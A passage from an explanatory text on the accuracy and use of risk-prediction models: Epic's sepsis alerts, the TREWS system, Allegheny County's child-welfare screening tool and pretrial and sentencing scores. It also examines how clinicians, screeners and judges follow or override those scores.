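The model alerted for 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It gave no alert for 29,775 of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Of the 6,971 patients who had an alert, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, or about one in eight.

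A hospital can work out the positive predictive value (PPV) without the full table if it knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the *prevalence*, which is the share of patients who develop sepsis. A correct alert requires a patient who has sepsis and whom the model catches, so correct alerts make up a share sensitivity × prevalence of all hospitalisations. False alerts make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Therefore

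PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

With the Michigan figures, the PPV is (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or about 0.12. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1, so false alerts for 17% of the first group far outnumber correct alerts for 33% of the second. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would be 33% on a ward where 20% of patients developed sepsis and 4% on a ward where 2% did.

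The AUROC was 0.63, which means that in 63% of random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis had the higher score. MedCity News (2021) and Tech Brew (2021) both incorrectly reported this as the model being correct 63% of the time. At the threshold of 6, the model was correct for 80% of hospitalisations, but a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%.

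Many of the 843 correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the results. It had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, but wasn't wrong. He objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little use to a hospital or its patients.

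Epic also said that the study had used a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alerts, and had left out the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would then have missed even more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it missed at 6. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUROC. Michigan's committee had also picked 6 from the range that Epic recommended.

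Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic also defended its model by citing a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. An inaccurate model can still save lives if staff respond to it and some of its few correct alerts come early enough. The Michigan study did not measure deaths, so it can't rule this out.

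In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also adopted the international Sepsis-3 definition. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens measurably around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer that an infection was suspected from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

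In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set a threshold for each health system that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
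| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Even with the new version, at least 74% of alerts at every site were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital also can't simply use another's threshold. For example, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

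The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught about 42% of all cases.

PPV can be lower in a group where sepsis is more common. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the PPV was lower (13.7% against 22.9%). Old people are often ill in ways that resemble early sepsis, and among patients without sepsis, the software raised alerts for 32% of the older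 group and fewer than 1% of the younger group.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. In its 2021 reply, Epic made hospitals responsible for tuning the model, which leaves them accountable for its accuracy even though Epic keeps its workings secret.

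### Why staff stop responding

A lower threshold catches more sepsis, but each extra case takes more alerts to find than those caught at the higher threshold. In the table, 660 of 10,000 patients develop sepsis. The middle row uses the sensitivity and specificity measured at Michigan in 2021. The other two rows use made-up values that are plausible for a model that distinguishes patients with and without sepsis this poorly.

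| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 95% | 566 | 99 | 5.7 |
| Middle | 33% | 83% | 1,806 | 218 | 8.3 |
| Low | 60% | 55% | 4,599 | 396 | 11.6 |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 2,793 alerts and catches 178 more cases. That is almost 16 alerts for each additional case, more than the average for all caught cases.

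These figures count one alert per patient, but the model produces a new score several times an hour, so a patient whose score stays high can trigger repeated alerts. Healthcare Innovation reports that if clinicians at Michigan had reassessed patients each time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case. Tuttle and colleagues compared both ways of counting for the second version of the model. It gave 6 false alerts for every true one when counted by patient and 24 when counted by prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift. The count by prediction treated an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours.

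People respond less to an alarm that is usually false, an effect hospitals call *alert fatigue*. Epic's first sepsis model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. At one hospital that Aquino described in CAP Today, staff responded to perhaps 50% to 60% of sepsis alerts within 30 minutes.

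Alert fatigue can cancel the gain from a lower threshold. Suppose staff follow up half the alerts at the middle threshold, chosen more or less at random because true and false alerts look alike on the screen. They reach 109 of the 218 patients with sepsis whom the model flags. The low threshold nearly doubles the model's sensitivity, flagging 396 patients with sepsis, but it also produces two and a half times as many alerts. If staff then follow up only a quarter of the alerts, they reach 99 patients with sepsis, ten fewer than at the middle threshold.

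Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient for some hours after one fires. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, however, muting lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, which then mutes the software as the real onset approaches.

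### Alerts that follow the doctor

A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects it at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Once the orders enter the record, they raise the software's risk score, which triggers an alert at 2:20. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the alert with the criteria would count this as a successful prediction 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor ordered treatment 20 minutes before the alert.

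The first Epic model was vulnerable to this problem because its inputs included antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues measured the effect using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of the late scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
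| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no better at identifying sepsis than picking a patient at random.

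Some of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, so any model would do worse. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and no orders or treatments. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, lack of early data could explain more than half of Epic's drop between the last two rows, and reliance on doctors' actions could explain the rest. The cause makes little difference to a nurse, because neither model could find sepsis before her colleagues did.

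Similarly, in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model's first version gave staff in two Houston emergency departments a median warning time of 0 minutes.

The second version depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four sites. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

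A sepsis alert that comes a few hours ahead may still be too late if the model is trained to predict a moment after clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use as their training label. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 five hours ahead would therefore alert two hours after the time clinicians chose. The real gap is probably smaller, because clinicians who read a written case for a sepsis survey may well suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

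### TREWS and the patients whose alerts were confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. The version described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* raises an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, a change that clinicians had asked for. It also accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. Clinicians respond on a page in the medical record, where they enter whether they think the patient has sepsis.

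Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and raised 31,591 alerts, on about 7% of visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Epic's, because the alert itself may influence the clinician who confirms it, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria afterwards. Still, clinicians confirmed more than one in three TREWS alerts, which gives staff a much better reason to check them.

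Adams, Henry and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes with TREWS in 2022. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the study focused on 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for severity and symptoms, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This is a relative reduction of about 19%.

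The study compares patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none. It has no comparison group without alerts, because all 6,877 patients had one. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Clinicians quickly confirm cases with typical symptoms, while patients with vague symptoms are harder to diagnose and may be more likely to die regardless of the software.

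A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 have clear symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the clear cases within three hours and 40% of the vague ones. In this example, prompt confirmation has no effect on survival.

| | Clear cases | Vague cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
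| Confirmed within 3 hours | 480 | 160 | 48 + 32 = 80 of 640 | 12.5% |
| Not confirmed in time | 120 | 240 | 12 + 48 = 60 of 360 | 16.7% |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly, even though the alert has no benefit. Adjustment removes this difference if the record shows how clear the symptoms were, and Adams and colleagues adjusted for many factors. As in the PRAIM breast-screening study, adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a short-staffed night when alerts went unanswered and all other care was slower too.

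### When treatment changes the outcome

Sepsis alerts are meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis, but successful treatment makes the alerts look less accurate. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert, and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Staff give all 100 early antibiotics, which prevents half of the 40 cases. The hospital's records now show 20 sepsis cases among 100 alerts. The measured positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 20% instead of 40%, because the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

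If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it can create a harmful feedback loop. The model learns to predict a 20% risk for patients like these and may score the next ones below the threshold. Those patients then get no early treatment, and 40% of them develop sepsis.

An alert can also affect the data used to judge whether it was correct. Researchers infer suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose organ function worsens for some other reason can meet the Sepsis-3 definition if an alert prompts a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. They were partly reassured that the share of patients with sepsis did not change when the second version replaced the first. But the hospitals had used the first version's alerts until then, so the earlier share may have had the same bias.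 Cases that were prevented could also have offset any that the bias added. Their definition also leaves out patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. Risk scores for officials have a more severe form of this problem, because a decision can keep the outcome from being observed at all.

A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a model silently, recording its scores without showing alerts. The Boston hospitals did this with the second Epic version before putting it into use. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently, because their hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Silent running also can't show whether alerts help, because that requires comparing patients whose clinicians receive alerts with similar patients whose clinicians don't, ideally assigned at random.

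*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients after machine-learning alerts went into use. One was the TREWS study. Another was a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with alerts, compared with about 60% without. Giving antibiotics sooner is meant to improve survival, but faster treatment does not prove that more patients survived. False alerts can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause harm.

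The evidence on deaths comes mostly from pooled studies of different systems. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Average mortality was 14%, so this would mean roughly 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. A hospital can't infer from this average whether the model it has bought will do the same. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study mortality when they validated the second Epic version, so their results don't show whether it saves lives.

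## Risk scores for child-protection staff and judges

Officials who use risk scores often can't find out whether the predicted outcome would have happened, whereas hospitals usually learn whether a patient developed sepsis. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come to court. If a child-protection office decides not to investigate a report about a family, it may never learn what an investigator would have found. In both settings, the official may overrule the model's score. Defenders of the scores often call this power a safeguard, so it matters how officials use it.

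### A score for each hotline report

Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports to investigate. They have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Before that, they searched families' records by hand. In that earlier period, they turned away 27% of the highest-risk cases and sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

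De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked:

1. A screener takes the call and can open the records of everyone involved, including earlier reports, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
2. Two models use the same kinds of records to estimate, for each child, the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home and the probability of another report.
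3. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each number standing for a twentieth of cases.
4. The screener sees one number, the highest score of any child on either model.
5. The screener "screens in" the report, which starts an investigation, or "screens it out".
6. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

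State law requires an investigation of reports of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score. These make up about 18% of reports, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which concern matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use.

The label "mandatory" is misleading. The county's web page says staff must investigate the highest-scoring reports, but *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a research summary by the same department, describes investigation as a default that supervisors can override "and do so regularly". A later "low-risk protocol" sets the opposite default, with the software proposing no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7 years old.

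The county doesn't share the score beyond call screening, so the investigator who visits the family makes a judgement without it.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

Some time after the launch, a fault was discovered that had made the tool show wrong scores for some reports. Database queries had returned zeros in place of real values, so the calculation could miss a family's earlier contact with child-protection staff. Researchers could not ethically show staff false scores about real children on purpose, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could study these accidental errors. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score displayed. Their data covered 11,802 reports, up to December 2017, for which screeners saw a score and were free to decide. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

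| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory, but the recalculated score was too low for the label | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

Screeners coped well with scores that were too low, investigating these reports about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label, regardless of the displayed score. The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

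The evidence that scores that were too high influenced screeners was weaker. Below the top of the scale, screeners treated overstated scores much like correct ones. They investigated 57% of the reports that were mistakenly given the mandatory label, compared with about 45% of all reports in the study. This doesn't prove that the label influenced them, since many of these families may have had fairly high scores even without the error.

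A made-up example shows how well staff distinguished mistaken labels from correct ones. Suppose 1,000 reports carry the mandatory label, 200 of them by mistake. At the rates in the table, staff would override 86 of the 200 mistaken labels (43%) and 254 of the 800 labels that the software calculated correctly (32%), or 340 in total. This is better than chance, but not by much. Some of those 254 overrides may still be good decisions. A screener may know, for example, that a colleague visited the family last week.

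The screeners could catch understated scores because the fault had damaged only the model's copy of the data. They still had the caller's account and the original records, just as the invoice clerk had the scan. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who learn the job with the tool would do as well.

The study's finding is narrower than its title suggests. It counts a score as correct if it matches what the same model would have produced with the right inputs. Screeners' decisions followed these corrected scores more closely than the faulty ones, but the study can't show whether screeners notice when a properly working model is wrong about a child. Such errors may come from information missing from the records as well, in which case the screener has only the phone call to go on.

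### Racial gaps with and without discretion

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical in which every child the tool placed in its high-risk group was investigated. It concluded that staff had kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have. The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

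| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, imaginary | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last two gaps were 9 and 20 points in the original paper, so the main finding held. Part of the difference arises because the hypothetical rule would investigate 58% of all children, more than staff ever did and more than the county had proposed. But the rule would also be more unequal in relative terms, making Black children 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated, compared with 1.16 times when staff made the decisions.

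The row for the years before the tool shows that staff produced almost the same gap without it as with it. Staff discretion seems to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, but these figures give little sign that the tool and the staff together narrowed it.

The re-run reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but with the new data it was less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. A county can't use such a figure to decide how much freedom to give its screeners if changing which reports are counted can reverse the ranking.

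In an investigation that drew on research about the tool, Associated Press journalists questioned its reliability and reported that it flagged a disproportionate number of Black children (*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, on WHYY's site). NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* reports county officials' reply that social workers can override the tool and that it does not apply to physical or sexual abuse. In 2023 the Justice Department was examining whether the tool could lead to discrimination against families with disabilities, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023).

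*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out a weakness in the county's reply, calling it ironic that call screeners now have to mitigate the bias of a tool the county introduced to improve decisions. If the small gap depends on the screeners, it also depends on whether they have the time and records to disagree with the tool.

The county also commissioned and published a more favourable study by Stanford University researchers, who compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. They estimated that the racial gap in discretionary investigations had shrunk by 32%, although this could have been due to chance. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using the county's data and a different method, estimated a statistically significant reduction of 46%. The raw figures in the table show a reduction of about 9%. The size of the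 change remains uncertain because these studies cover different periods and make different adjustments, and the later Stanford period includes the first year of the pandemic.

The Stanford evaluation also shows why a comparison group matters. After the tool was introduced, the share of investigated children whose families had a case opened for services fell by 20%. It also fell by 18.4% for the reports that staff had to investigate by law, where the score played no role, so most of the drop had some other cause.

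### Decisions that hide their own results

The accuracy figures changed so easily partly because many cases have no outcome that anyone can check. The official's decision determines which cases have one, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem.

| Decision | What the records show later | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a family | What the investigator finds and whether the child is removed | What would have happened without the visit |
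| Screen a family out | Another report, if somebody makes one | What an investigator would have found |
| Release a defendant | Missed hearings and new arrests | Crimes that never reach the police |
| Detain a defendant | Nothing about her conduct outside jail | Whether she would have come to court |

Suppose 200 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 100 of them, and 20 miss a hearing. She detains the other 100 because something in the courtroom worries her. If she noticed a real sign of risk, perhaps 50 of them would have missed a hearing. If she reacted to an irrelevant detail, 20 would have, the same as in the released group. The court's records would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether her overrides were valuable or useless.

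The score is just as hard to evaluate. Among released defendants with that score, 20% missed a hearing, so an estimate of 20% looks perfectly calibrated. But if all 200 defendants had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 60%, because we don't know how many of the detained defendants would have missed a hearing.

Screening decisions also affect the outcome the score is meant to predict, because a child can hardly be removed from home without an investigation. For example, 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring families might have exactly the same problems. If screeners investigate 70 of the high-scoring families and 30 of the low-scoring ones, and one investigation in ten ends in a removal, the records will show 7 removals in the first group and 3 in the second. The score then appears to separate risky families from safe ones, although the whole difference came from how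 screeners responded to it. A new model trained on these records would learn the same pattern. Intervention can also prevent the predicted harm, as early antibiotics do for sepsis, which would make a good score look less accurate.

### A trial that used hospital records

Studies can avoid much of this problem by using an outcome that can be observed for everyone, whatever the official decided. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used hospital admissions in a randomised trial in a Colorado county. The tool, which was similar to Allegheny's, gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and could see the scores only for a randomly chosen set of families. They did not have to open the tool or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they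 had access.

In a sample of 4,681 children, those whose teams had the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. These teams more often investigated children who later came to harm, and less often investigated healthier ones, than teams without it. They did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that teams typed during their meetings. Teams that could see a score seem to have spent less effort looking up a family's history and more on what had changed since, such as who now lived in the home. The score predicts risk from the past, but the social workers also had to judge whether another investigation would help, which the model did not estimate.

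They also estimated that the score alone would probably have done worse than the teams with the tool. The trial could not test this because the law did not permit a group of families without human decisions.

The evidence on race is weaker. According to Allegheny County's summary of research, an earlier version of the trial paper found a statistically significant 56% reduction in the racial gap in hospitalisations. In the latest version, Grimon and Mills write that the racial gaps in harm roughly halved, but these estimates are not significant by the usual standard. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black. The more robust finding is that teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children.

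Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, also in Colorado, help explain how a score can matter when staff don't follow it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool gave too much weight to old records and left out context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but the researchers found no opposition to the tool on principle.

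In the trial, access to the tool changed which children received a visit. But a county would find little influence in either place if it measured how often decisions match the score.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

American courts use risk scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and in some states to help choose a sentence. Most of these tools are simpler than Allegheny's. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, cites a survey of six pretrial instruments with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73. The tools therefore rank defendants better than chance but make many mistakes. Few studies check whether their probabilities are calibrated.

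In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when making bail decisions, but left the decision to them. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed the way they set bail but released only slightly more people. These changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Albright found that judges' responses to risk scores widened the racial gap in detention in Kentucky in two ways, according to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues. First, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so the extra releases went mainly to places with fewer Black defendants. This could happen even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Second, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for different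 trends between regions, so researchers disagree about the overall result.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 because the legislature wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The tool recommends alternatives for some of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found that judges often departed from its advice and that its influence declined over the years. They estimate that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. For this estimate, they assumed that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score. As with the 200 defendants above, the assumption fails if judges imprisoned people for good reasons that the score left out.

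The offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict when Virginia's judges departed from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while being Black was associated with longer ones. A judge who is more lenient than the tool advises has not necessarily misjudged the risk. She may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame, and sentencing law lets her weigh blame as well as risk. It is much harder to find a legitimate reason for the pattern by race, although differences between cases that the researchers did not measure could explain it.

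### The randomised bail trial

The first randomised field trial of risk scores in court covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could release the defendant on a signed promise to return, or demand a small or large cash bond. Because staff had scored every case, researchers could see what the PSA would have recommended when the judge decided without it.

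When the score was available, the decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time. The rate of decisions that turned out too harsh or too lenient did not differ significantly between cases with and without the score. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

Only the comparison with the other group measures how much the score influenced decisions. The 70% figure doesn't, because a judge who had never seen the score might have made the same decision in 68% of cases, for example by releasing a first offender with a minor charge.

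Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the trial that the technology is "far from having a transformative impact on criminal justice". That is a fair conclusion about large effects, but the trial could have missed a small one. About 30% of defendants had one of the main bad outcomes, and with about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 4 percentage points. A tool that cut missed hearings from 30% to 27% would matter to a busy court, but the trial would probably not have shown a statistically significant effect.

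Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review refers to "judges" in the trial, but Grimon and Mills note that the published evaluation covered only one. Randomising cases makes the comparison fair for that judge but can't show how the county's other judges would respond, and the Kentucky studies give reason to expect wide differences between judges.

The wider literature is less reliable. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration where courts used risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but if 40% of people would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio would lower the share to about 30%. More than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

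### Too little reliance or too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign in courts of the automation bias that critics of risk scores often fear among judges. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. On this evidence, judges more commonly neglect the scores than rely on them too much.

Whether neglect does harm depends on whether the score is better than the judge. The best evidence that it can be comes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who studied bail decisions where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They trained their own model and used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges at random. In simplified form, the method works like this:

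1. A lenient and a strict judge each receive 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants and the strict one releases 80.
2. The model picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, as if to detain them too.
3. The researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80.

Everyone in the comparison was released, so all the outcomes are known. If fewer of the model's 80 miss court, the model chose its extra detentions better than the strict judge did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their model could cut crime (measured mainly by missed hearings) by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious.

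In the bail trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations contained more errors than decisions made without the score, and would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often. Ignoring the PSA therefore didn't make a judge's decisions worse, whereas ignoring the model of Kleinberg and colleagues might have made them considerably worse. An agency therefore can't tell from a high override rate whether its staff need more training or its tool needs replacing.

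A high override rate does not rule out automation bias. Someone who rejects 30% of recommendations may still accept most of the wrong ones, as Allegheny's screeners did with the mistaken mandatory labels. In an older study from Maryland, clerical mistakes had given judges wrong sentencing recommendations. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. An average across both kinds of error would hide this difference. Experiments can separate the two tendencies more cleanly by showing reviewers right and wrong advice on cases with known answers.

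### Overrides that correct errors and overrides that add them

Discretion protects people only if officials use it on the right cases. Angelova and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which judges do this, in a study of 62 bail judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, and others made worse ones. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

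A court that removed all judges' discretion would lose the better judges' corrections along with the other judges' mistakes. Rambachan (2024) reached a similar result using Kleinberg and colleagues' data. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting risk. Having a model make only the decisions subject to these errors improved results, but having it make all decisions did so only under some assumptions about how to weigh detention against crime.

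The same screener may override a faulty high score in one case and dismiss a correct one in another because the parents sound respectable on the phone. Allegheny's figures are compatible with this, because they show only the net effect of all overrides. The county told its critics that staff can override the tool, which means that staff make the final decision, but this doesn't show whether families are better off as a result.

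The scoring system also affects who answers for a bad decision. The screener or supervisor makes the choice, but the county set the threshold of 18 and chose the software's default option. A supervisor who wrongly overrides a high score has departed from an official recommendation in writing, whereas one who accepts it and sends an investigator to a harmless family has followed procedure. Staff therefore have a reason to accept high scores they doubt. The family cannot dispute the score, because the county keeps it within call screening.

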